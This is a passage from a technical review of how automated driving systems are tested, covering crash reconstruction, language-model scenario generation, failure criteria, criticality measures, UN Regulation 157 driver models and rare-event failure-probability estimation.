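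The Waymo car avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without hard braking or sharp steering. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that some of the human drivers may have failed to do the same because they were distracted, but also that the reconstructed movements may be inaccurate. Police reports can't settle this because they would not show whether a driver had been distracted or drowsy.

In a second study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, the same team (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) compared Waymo's software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive, rather than with drivers who may have been distracted. They reran the 16 responder simulations that had required urgent action, this time with the model driving. The model avoided 10 of the crashes and the software avoided 12. The software also had the lower risk of serious injury in every case. But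 the model and the software were tested in the same reconstructions, so the study doesn't show whether the reconstructions were accurate.

Records of human crashes also leave out mistakes that only an automated car would make. Scanlon and colleagues say that simulating human crashes is therefore not enough to show that a car is ready for the road. They say Waymo looks for such mistakes with other methods, including hazard analysis.

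### Turning crash reports into code

Reconstructing crashes takes specialists a lot of work, so researchers have begun to automate it with large language models, which generate text and code. Vision-language models can also use images, such as the diagram in a crash report. Researchers use similar models to write test tasks for robots.

The model usually starts by listing the road users, their positions and what each did. It then writes this as scenario code, for example in OpenSCENARIO or Scenic. Another program checks whether the code is valid and runs in the simulator, and the model uses any error messages to repair it. Code that runs may still simulate the wrong crash, so somebody also has to compare the result with the crash report.

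In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to reports of crashes involving automated vehicles in California. They collected 387 reports and removed rear-end collisions, which left 180. They grouped similar reports and dropped the simplest cases to get 33 starting scenarios. The language model DeepSeek described each road user's behaviour as a sequence drawn from 13 basic actions, and its location as one of seven positions relative to the automated car. A program then found a suitable road on an existing map, and DeepSeek filled in an OpenSCENARIO template.

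DeepSeek identified the number and type of other road users correctly about 97% of the time, but their positions only 88% of the time and their actions 90%. Ji and colleagues corrected these errors by hand. All 33 scenarios then ran, and three of the researchers judged that 31 matched the reports. Because of the corrections, these results don't show how well the process would work unsupervised. A match also has limited meaning, since the reports often omit details. Where a report gave no speed, for instance, Txt2Sce used 6 m/s for a car and 3 m/s for a bicycle.

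Ji and colleagues then varied the weather, speeds, vehicle types and other details to produce 4,373 scenarios. They used 1,832 of them to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and recorded 1,788 cases of unexpected behaviour. Most were jerky or abrupt movements, and 179 were collisions. The tests also uncovered software faults, including one that kept Autoware from setting off if it received its destination after its control programs had started.

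### When the model ignores the report

*SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a model will rely on its general knowledge instead of the report. For example, a report might describe a two-lane road, but the model writes four lanes because four is more common in its training data.

Their system uses a technique called context-aware decoding. Each time the model has to choose the next piece of text, it scores the options once with the crash report and once without it. The system combines the two scores like this:

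adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with report − α × score without report.

The number α controls how strongly the system favours the report, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.7. Suppose the only options are "two" and "four", and the model gives each a 50% chance with the report. Without the report, it gives "two" a 20% chance and "four" an 80% chance. Because the report makes "two" more likely, the adjustment raises the chance of "two" from 50% to about 73%.

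SG-CADVLM generates a new road network from a crash report's text and road diagram, then writes the vehicles' movements. The model has up to ten repair attempts in each stage. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 109 American crash reports, and 77.5% or 82.6% of the scenarios ran without manual correction, depending on the underlying model. The 77.5% fell to 51.4% when the model could not look up software documentation and examples.

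The roads were still often wrong. With the Qwen model, lane counts differed from those in hand-built versions by an average of 23.9%, compared with 33.0% when Qwen was given only the text and no context-aware decoding. Zhao and colleagues also classed 88.1% of the scenarios as critical or high risk, against 31.2% for an earlier system. The rating measures how close the vehicles came to colliding, so a scenario could be rated high risk while showing a different crash from the one in the report.

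Zhao and colleagues also tested the model with less informative sources. In this test, 79.8% of scenarios ran with the full report, and 38.5% ran when the text and diagram contradicted each other. Only 4.6% ran when the input contained little more than the fact that a collision had occurred, partly because the model sometimes output a refusal instead of a scenario. The researchers see these refusals as a strength, and they are right that no scenario is better than an invented one presented as a reconstruction. But the few scenarios that still ran must have been almost entirely invented.

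### Do language models add anything new?

A language model's general knowledge could help testers find hazards they had not foreseen. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SCENGE as a way to generate novel threats. A tester describes a harmless situation, such as a car driving round a corner, and a language model adds a road user who makes it dangerous. Liu and colleagues guide the model with 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that commonly lead to crashes. SCENGE then turns the model's description into a Scenic program, adds ten more vehicles and adjusts the paths of four of them to block the tested car's view or leave it less room to escape.

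Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenarios from eight basic situations and tested three driving agents in them. The agents crashed in 82.0% of runs, compared with 75.1% in scenarios from the best of five earlier methods. The paper's headline improvement of 31.96% is the percentage-point difference from the average of all five. The scenarios had a much smaller effect on LMDrive, a driving system built on a large vision-language model, whose driving score fell from 87.7 in harmless situations to 80.4. The adjusted vehicles follow fixed paths, as in log replay, so real drivers might have prevented some of the crashes by reacting.

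A high crash rate doesn't show that the scenarios are new. Liu and colleagues took their eight basic situations from the same American catalogue of crash types as the 14 examples they gave the model. One of their main illustrations, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, closely resembles the child running out from between parked vehicles in the hazard analysis described earlier. Removing the 14 crash types from the model's reference material reduced the crash rate only slightly, to 80.5%. The model may have thought of other dangers, or it may have already known the common crash types from its training, and the crash rate doesn't show which.

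Txt2Sce produced 1,519 categories of scenario from 33 starting points, but this variety came from automatically changing details after the language model had finished. The new combinations may be useful, as the faults in Autoware suggest, but they vary only the elements that Ji and colleagues chose.

Language models can plausibly help by suggesting things missing from a tester's list. Their training text includes accounts of cows on roads, so a model could propose a loose cow, and perhaps a farmer trying to catch it, without being given either. But the rest of the system has to be able to use the suggestion. SCENGE's template, for example, has fields for one threatening road user, the type of road and the state of the traffic lights, but none for smoke drifting across the road.

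There is also reason to expect models to favour familiar accidents. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies and found that poor performance on situations with little training data was a common limitation. Novelty is also hard to measure. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that all the earlier reviews they examined called checking scenarios a major challenge, partly because there are no standard measures of quality. A more direct test would be to give a model only crash reports from before a certain date and see whether it proposes types of crash that first appeared later. The model's training data would also have to end before that date, or it might be repeating what it had learned.

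## Deciding whether a run counts as a failure

A crash rate depends on which runs the tester counts as failures. A failure criterion classifies each run as a failure or not, which testers need in order to estimate how often a system fails. A criticality measure gives each run a number for how close it came to harm. A search for dangerous scenarios needs this number because it shows which of two crash-free runs came closer to a crash.

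### Failures without a crash

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used three failure criteria to test the planning program in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. A run failed if the car hit something, stood still for too long without a reason, or did not complete its mission, such as reaching its destination or pulling over in an emergency. They ran 20,635 tests and found 520 failures, which they traced to 15 causes. At least 407 of the failures involved no collision, so counting only crashes would have missed most of them.

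In one such failure, the car tried to change lanes near a stop sign and couldn't, so Apollo planned a new route. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, and Apollo switched from its stop-sign routine to ordinary lane following. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it. Only the stop-sign routine can remove a stop sign's wall, so the wall stayed in place and the car never moved again.

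A run can meet all three criteria and still be a failure. A car that drives through floodwater and arrives on time would pass, yet one recall concerned cars that detected a flooded road, slowed down and kept driving.

### Measuring a near miss

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. Most measures capture only part of that risk. Suppose another car cuts in 20 metres ahead of the tested car and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. Three common measures work like this:

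- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 2 seconds. It assumes that both cars keep their present speed and direction.
- Required deceleration is the steady braking v²/(2d) from the earlier cut-in examples, here 2.5 m/s², ignoring reaction time.
- Minimum distance is the smallest gap during the run, so the tester knows it only afterwards.

The first two change from moment to moment, and testers usually keep the worst value of each. The table compares a prompt system, which brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as the other car cuts in, with a late one, which waits a second and then brakes at 6 m/s².

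| Worst value in the run | Prompt system | Late system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 1.9 s | 0.7 s |
| Required deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Distance | 7.5 m | 1.7 m |

Neither system crashes, so a collision criterion would pass both, but all three measures show that the late system came much closer.

Time to collision, required braking and distance don't always agree on how dangerous a situation is. A gap of 20 metres closing at 10 m/s and a gap of 40 metres closing at 20 m/s both give a time to collision of 2 seconds, but the first needs 2.5 m/s² of braking and the second needs 5 m/s². Distance is the only one of the three that shows the danger when one car follows another 2 metres behind, both at 30 m/s. The time to collision is infinite and no braking is needed, but the driver behind would have almost no time to react if the car ahead braked.

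Time to collision works especially badly at junctions. Two cars from different streets may cross the same spot half a second apart, but if the tester treats each car as a point moving at constant speed, the points never meet and the time to collision is infinite. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the cars their real size or considering several possible paths for each, but Westhofen and colleagues still advise combining several measures at urban junctions.

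None of the three measures accounts for how badly a crash would injure someone. The time to collision is 1 second for a closing speed of 2 m/s and a gap of 2 metres, and also for 20 m/s and 20 metres, but the slower crash would dent a bumper while the faster one could kill someone. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes measures that add severity, such as Chan's crash index.

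### Turning a rule into a margin

Testers can also write their own rules and measure how far a run keeps or breaks them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, using terms such as "always" and "eventually". One rule might be "always stay at least 2 metres from the car ahead". The run's robustness is then

robustness = smallest value of (distance − 2 metres) during the run.

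The prompt system scores +5.5 metres and the late system scores −0.3 metres. The sign shows whether the system kept or broke the rule, and the size shows by how much. For an "eventually" rule, such as "eventually reach the exit", the score comes from the best moment instead of the worst.

When a tester joins two rules with "and", the combined robustness is the smaller of the two margins. Suppose the tester adds the rule "never brake harder than 5 m/s²". The late system brakes at 6 m/s², so its margin on this rule is −1. That is lower than its −0.3 on the distance rule, so the combined score is −1. But if the tester measures braking in multiples of gravity, the braking margin is only −0.1 and the combined score is −0.3. The choice of units could therefore determine whether a search using this score looks for hard braking or short distances. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that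 rule makes the margins comparable, but someone still has to choose those values.

Robustness for an "always" rule also ignores duration. A car that dips to 1.7 metres for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that stays there for ten seconds.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A tester can make any system crash by having another car cut in 3 metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower. Braking in time would require a deceleration of 16.7 m/s², well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. *AuthSim* (2025) notes that braking alone can't prevent a crash if the required deceleration exceeds what the car can achieve. The simplest filter therefore discards runs that exceed this limit, or at least counts them separately.

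The same calculation can show that a crash was the system's fault. In one test, Kim and colleagues found that Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle from about 20 metres away. The car needed about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 6 m/s², but it hit the vehicle because its path-smoothing program prevented full braking.

A braking filter assumes that the car can brake at full force immediately, and it usually ignores steering. The choice of when to start the calculation matters even more. A car driving too fast in fog may be unable to stop in time once it detects a stationary lorry. If the tester starts the calculation at that moment, the crash won't count as a failure, even though the car could have avoided it by slowing down earlier.

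### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cut-ins, the regulation includes a formula. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

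when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, where v is the speed difference. At 10 m/s this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The formula assumes that the other car keeps its speed, and it applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised a similar formula in draft European rules because the 0.3-metre condition left out common dangerous cut-ins.

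The regulation also provides two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. If the modeled driver crashes in a simulated scenario, the crash counts as unpreventable.

The fixed-delay model detects a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. It never steers. If the gap is 20 metres at detection and closing at 10 m/s, it shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts, and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash rises from 2.5 to 5.9 m/s². Because the braking builds up gradually, the model needs about 21 metres in all, so it hits the other car and the crash counts as unpreventable.

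The formula can give a different result for the same cut-in. If the other car takes another 0.7 seconds to get 0.3 metres over the line, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds by then, so the system must avoid the crash. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because the regulation expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that a human could not.

The anticipating model predicts whether the other car will enter its path and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a moderate risk and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

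Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They took 38 cut-ins from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving, all near-crashes in which the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and replaced it with a model's response. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash.

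The fixed-delay model crashed in three of the 38 events. It reacted in 34 and braked later than the human in 27, with a median delay of half a second. It did worst when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its reaction time stays the same however urgent the situation is. The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

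Testers who use the fixed-delay model as a benchmark could therefore excuse a system for crashes that ordinary people avoid. With the anticipating model, they could fault a system for crashes that a careful human would not avoid either, because a driver who brakes at every small drift may avoid more crashes. The sample is small, and two-thirds of its drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably average or somewhat worse, which makes the fixed-delay model's crashes harder to defend. Test results also depend on how the tester sets up the scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the regulation's three scenario types and found that the effect of choosing different parameters varied with the driver model and the test criteria.

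### Blame by formula

Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, assigns blame by checking whether each car kept a safe distance and responded properly when the distance became too short. For a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed u, the safe distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here t is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it must then achieve, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 110 metres.

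A driver who cuts in 20 metres ahead has therefore created the danger. The tested car must still start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second. The late system in the earlier example waits a second, so it breaks the rule even though it avoids the crash. A system that responds properly and still crashes is not to blame for following too closely.

These verdicts depend on the agreed values. Raising b to 6 m/s² cuts the safe distance to about 70 metres. The method also assumes that other drivers stay within the agreed limits, which they may not do on ice or in an emergency. Another of its rules requires a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another, and the United Nations regulation has a similar rule. To apply either rule, the tester has to work out what the car could have done.

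### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses the always-attentive driver model that Scanlon and colleagues applied to reconstructed fatal crashes, and calls it NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain how Waymo uses it to set the pass mark for emergencies that another road user causes. They fitted the model's response time to data from human drivers. They simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best of the three outcomes.

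NIEON is a demanding standard because the modelled driver never looks away from the road and can try three manoeuvres and keep the best, which no human driver can do. Waymo therefore groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user, and requires its software to get comparable or better results than the model in each group rather than in every scenario. This stops good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, but a group's average can still hide one bad scenario. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, so the results don't give a crash rate.

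Waymo built the model that sets the pass mark for its own tests, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying it sometimes takes expert judgement. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a more realistic model, Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD uses active inference, a theory that people constantly predict what will happen and act to bring about what they want.

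### Can testers define correct driving?

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can fully specify correct driving as a yes-or-no property. In their example, an out-of-control truck approaches from behind and the car runs a red light to escape it. Whether this is correct depends on how much the car endangers people nearby and whether the specification forbids it. A tester could add an exception for trucks, but that exception would need its own exceptions, such as when a child is crossing, and people would disagree about some of them.

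One option is to rank the rules, with preventing injury above obeying traffic lights and obeying traffic lights above comfort. This ranking lets the car run the red light to escape the truck if doing so harms nobody. But suppose that staying put means a certain but gentle bump from behind, while running the light carries a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian at speed. Both choices involve injury, so the tester has to weigh probability against severity, which the ranking doesn't do. A strict ranking also puts even the smallest reduction in injury risk above everything else, so a car that stayed parked would score very well.

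O'Kelly and colleagues instead propose a continuous measure of safety, such as the minimum time to collision, and estimate how often it falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. Under this measure, the car that escapes the truck passes if it keeps far enough from everyone else, so nobody has to write an exception. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates how likely a skilled and attentive driver would be to crash in the same types of scenario, which provides a baseline for comparison.

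This avoids listing every exception, but someone still has to make a value judgement in choosing the measure and the threshold. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction for no reason also passes, because time to collision doesn't measure compliance with traffic law. The estimate also includes crashes that are entirely another driver's fault. Including them is reasonable when comparing two systems in the same traffic, but it does little to help engineers decide what to fix.

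Testers can find many failures without a complete specification, which O'Kelly and colleagues rightly say is out of reach. The three criteria in SafePlanner fall far short of defining good driving, but Kim and colleagues used them to find faults in Apollo. They wrote fixes for four of the causes, and those failures disappeared. A sensible approach is to keep a short list of clear failures, use continuous measures to rank the remaining runs, and have people review the disputed ones.

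### When a robot succeeds unsafely

A robot can complete its task and still hurt somebody. If a tester counts every delivered mug as a success, a run in which the arm brushes a person on the way gets the same result as a clean delivery. Suppose one robot policy delivers 90 mugs in 100 attempts but hits a person in 12 of those deliveries, while another delivers 85 in 100 and hits a person in one. The first policy has the higher success rate, but the second makes more safe deliveries, 84 compared with 78.

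The tester needs limits on the force and speed of contact that depend on the part of the body and on what the robot is carrying. Forbidding all contact would be too strict, because handing someone a mug may involve touching their fingers. A light knock that is harmless when the mug is empty could spill hot coffee on someone when it is full.

In signal temporal logic, the tester could require that the mug eventually reaches the table and that the force on the person always stays below the limit. The combined robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so a perfect delivery can't make up for a hard knock. A score that added points for speed and subtracted points for contact could let a fast delivery make up for one. Both scores require the simulator to give the person a solid body and calculate contact forces. Otherwise the arm could pass through someone's sleeve and the run would still count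 as a clean delivery.

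## Estimating how often the system fails

Once testers have a failure criterion, they can estimate how often the system will fail on the road. The quantity they want is the probability of failure when scenarios occur as often as they do in real operation:

p = P(f(X) ≤ γ).

Here X is a scenario drawn at random from real traffic, f(X) is a safety measure such as the minimum time to collision, and a run counts as a failure if f(X) is at or below the threshold γ.

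*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes estimating how often a system fails from finding any failure and from finding the most likely one. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) points out that showing some failure exists is trivial in a setting as varied as city driving. A developer deciding whether to release a car needs to know how often it fails.

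### Adding up the scenario types

A tester can estimate the overall failure rate by adding up the failures expected from each scenario type. For each type, the expected number of failures over a given distance is the exposure multiplied by the probability of failure in each encounter. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Scenario type | Encounters per million miles | Failure probability per encounter | Failures per million miles |
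|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Lane closure | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Child runs out from between parked vehicles | 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.32 |

This car would fail about once every 3 million miles. Fewer than one in 2,000 encounters involve a child running out, but they account for more than 60% of the failures. If the car actually had 40 of these encounters per million miles instead of 20, the total would rise to 0.52 failures per million miles, so counting encounters accurately matters as much as simulating them accurately.

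The sum is correct only if the types don't overlap and none are missing. If cut-ins and lane closures are separate types, a cut-in at a lane closure is counted twice. Failures in a type that nobody listed are not counted at all. Each failure probability is also an average over gaps, speeds and other parameters, weighted by how often their values occur in traffic, and this average is the hard part to estimate.

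### What plain sampling costs

The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo sampling. The tester draws n scenarios from the real-world distribution, runs them and divides the number of failures by n. Each run fails with probability p, so the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of failures, so this is the square-root rule from the mileage calculation. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 10⁸ runs for the cut-in scenario in the table. At 10 seconds per run, one computer would need 32 years and a thousand computers would need 12 days.

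Plain sampling has advantages, though. The runs are independent, so any number of computers can share them, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables a scenario has. Testers can also usually tell when they have done too few runs, because they have seen at most two or three failures.

### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing scenarios from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Let g(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The tester gives each run a weight

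w(x) = g(x)/q(x)

and estimates p as the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by n. A scenario that the proposal makes 1,000 times more common therefore counts for a thousandth as much. On average, scenario x contributes q(x) × g(x)/q(x) = g(x), which is what it would contribute under plain sampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the proposal gives some chance to every failure that can happen in real traffic.

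Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶, 10% of the runs drawn from the proposal fail, and all the failures have the same importance weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. Only the share of runs that fail is uncertain, so the relative error is √(0.9/(0.1n)), or 3/√n. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 900 runs, compared with about 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo sampling.

The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would be enough to find p. But as O'Kelly and colleagues note, building this proposal requires already knowing p. Practical methods are attempts to approximate the ideal proposal.

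### How a failure region goes missing

A poor proposal can give a wrong estimate with a small error bar. Suppose the car fails in two kinds of cut-in, each with a probability of 0.5 in a million: those with a very short gap, and those with a comfortable gap but a low sun that blinds the camera. A tester who has thought only of short gaps chooses a proposal in which 10% of runs are short-gap failures and 0.01% are low-sun failures.

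In 900 runs, the tester should see about 90 short-gap failures, but there is a 91% chance of seeing no low-sun failures. In that case the estimate will be about 0.5 in a million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, while the true rate is 1 in a million. If one low-sun failure does turn up, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 6 in a million. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single experiment will probably give about half the true rate. Reducing the real error to 10% would take about 250,000 runs, and the tester would see no sign of this in the first 900.

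*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this problem in a much simpler system. A controller balances an upright pendulum while random forces push it, and fails if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees to either side. The true failure probability was about 20 in a million. The paper compares methods over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. One standard method, a version of the cross-entropy method, learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so repeating it would have made the estimates seem reliable. Plain sampling was off by 39% on average, but its spread of 99 points would have made its unreliability clear to anyone who repeated it.

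### Learning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

Testers seldom know in advance where the failures are, so most methods learn the proposal from earlier runs. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions whose parameters it can adjust, such as the average gap in a cut-in. It then works in rounds:

1. Draw a few thousand scenarios from the current proposal, starting with ordinary traffic.
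2. Run them and keep the most dangerous, for example the 1% with the lowest time to collision.
3. Weight these by how common they are in real traffic, and adjust the parameters to make similar scenarios more likely.
4. After a set number of rounds, draw a new sample from the best proposal and calculate the weighted estimate.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied this method to a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The tested car shared the road with five others, driven by neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic there. The method could change the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, as well as 404 numbers inside the networks that determined how the other cars drove. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds, so the results are not crash rates.

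The learned proposals moved the other cars to box in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. They produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. Many of these runs were sideswipes, because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for contact at the side than at the front or back.

The gain in precision was smaller. For a driving system that relied mainly on lidar, 100,000 runs with plain sampling gave an estimate of 20 ± 14 in a million for the probability of a dangerous event, and 100,000 runs from the learned proposal gave 20 ± 9. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the proposal. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5 in a million, so it would have been a better use of computing time. The method did better with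 a camera-based system, for which O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs to learn the proposal.

The learned proposal may also miss some failures. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, 1.3 million plain runs gave a failure probability of 1,330 ± 32 in a million for the lidar system, while the learned proposal gave 1,080 ± 95. For the camera system, the learned proposal gave the lower estimate at all four thresholds reported. This could be chance, especially since the results at different thresholds share the same runs, but missing a failure region would also lower the estimates. Comparing the two methods at a mild threshold, where plain sampling is practical, is a sensible check before trusting an estimate at a severe one.

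### Working down to rare failures in steps

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones and doesn't require choosing a family of distributions. If a tenth of cut-ins bring the time to collision below 4 seconds, a tenth of those bring it below 3 seconds, and so on, six steps are enough to reach a probability of one in a million. At each step, the tester keeps the most dangerous tenth of the runs, makes slightly altered copies of them, and discards any copy whose time to collision is not below the current threshold.

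If the runs at each step were independent, a relative error of 10% would require 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in total. In practice the method needs more, because altered copies resemble their originals and so the runs are not independent. The method also depends on the safety measure falling gradually as a failure approaches. In the low-sun example, the time to collision might stay high until the sun reaches the angle at which it blinds the camera, so the tester might discard the runs with the sun near that angle in the first step.

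Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling replaces the sharp cut-offs with gradual penalties. A run that just misses a level stays in the sample but counts for less, and the penalty for being safe grows from step to step. The method estimates each ratio from the overlap between one step's distribution and the next, and a neural network reshapes the distributions to increase that overlap. The method also uses gradients to find changes that make a scenario more dangerous.

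Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 runs. In one test, a rocket had to land on a pad with a radius of 15 metres in gusts of wind described by 100 variables, and missing the pad counted as failure. In another, a simulated car had to climb a hill. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true failure probability, which was around 20 in a million in both tests.

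| Method | Rocket landing | Hill-climbing car |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 105% | 49% |
| Multilevel splitting | 18% | 74% |
| Neural bridge sampling | 10% | 31% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car because the failures lay in a thin, oddly shaped region that altered copies of earlier samples rarely reached. In a simpler test problem, the adaptive methods were worth their overhead only for failure probabilities below about one in a thousand.

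Sinha and colleagues also compared two racing programs with nearly identical average scores, 903 and 899. The first was more than twice as likely to have a disastrous run (about 25 in a million, compared with 9.5 for the second). Plain sampling with the same budget couldn't distinguish them at the most extreme scores.

### When each simulation is expensive

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), presents a method for simulations so slow that even 30,000 runs are too many. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts whether the system will fail at untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is. Each round adds three simulation runs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one inside the predicted failure region.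 The method then estimates the failure probability by evaluating the surrogate, which runs quickly, at 250,000 settings and weighting each by how often it occurs in operation.

Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and counted a missed runway as a failure. Of 999 runs, 571 were failures, whereas plain sampling would have produced about six. They estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

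Nobody knows the true failure probability of the runway detector, so the 0.58% estimate has no independent check. The method's error was below 1% on three artificial problems with known answers, but each had only two variables. A grid with 500 values for each of ten variables would have 500¹⁰ points, so a larger problem would need a different way of sampling the surrogate. The method's main advantage is that it works when a run's only result is pass or fail, whereas the cross-entropy method and splitting need a graded score to rank runs.

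### Choosing each disturbance as the run unfolds

A driving scenario also unfolds over time. If a pedestrian can change direction ten times a second, a 20-second run involves 200 random choices, and the run's weight is the product of 200 ratios. Even if every ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can range from less than a billionth to more than 100 million. A few runs with very large weights can then determine most of the estimate.

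Delecki and colleagues make the proposal depend on the state of the system at each moment. In the pendulum example, this means it can push the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning and so find falls in both directions, whereas a proposal that doesn't depend on the state has to favour one direction. A neural network learns which push to apply in each state from runs that failed or came close.

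This cut the estimate's average error on the pendulum from 53% to 6%. In a second test, a car approached a pedestrian at a crossing while the method controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's perception. The estimate's error fell from 22% to 9%. In a third, the method disturbed the readings of an F-16's ground-avoidance system, and the estimate's error fell from 113% to 9%. The improvement is clear, but the smallest errors are hard to interpret because the "true" values were also estimates, taken from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contained only about 200 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%.

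### Training only on the critical moments

The largest speed-ups for driving come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Simulated traffic behaves normally almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one chosen vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

The ratio in the weight is exactly 1 whenever traffic behaves normally, so the weights don't vary wildly even over hundreds of time steps. Suppose a driver would cut in at a particular moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 2. The weight is then multiplied by 0.0002 if the driver cuts in and by about 2 if not.

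The network learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty for a larger weight. The network therefore scores best by making dangerous manoeuvres common where they lead to crashes. To get around the curse of rarity, Feng and colleagues delete the moments at which no manoeuvre could noticeably change the chance of a crash and join up the rest, so the score at the end of a run goes only to decisions that could have affected it. In a preliminary test, where a network was trained to cause as many crashes as possible, the deletion removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

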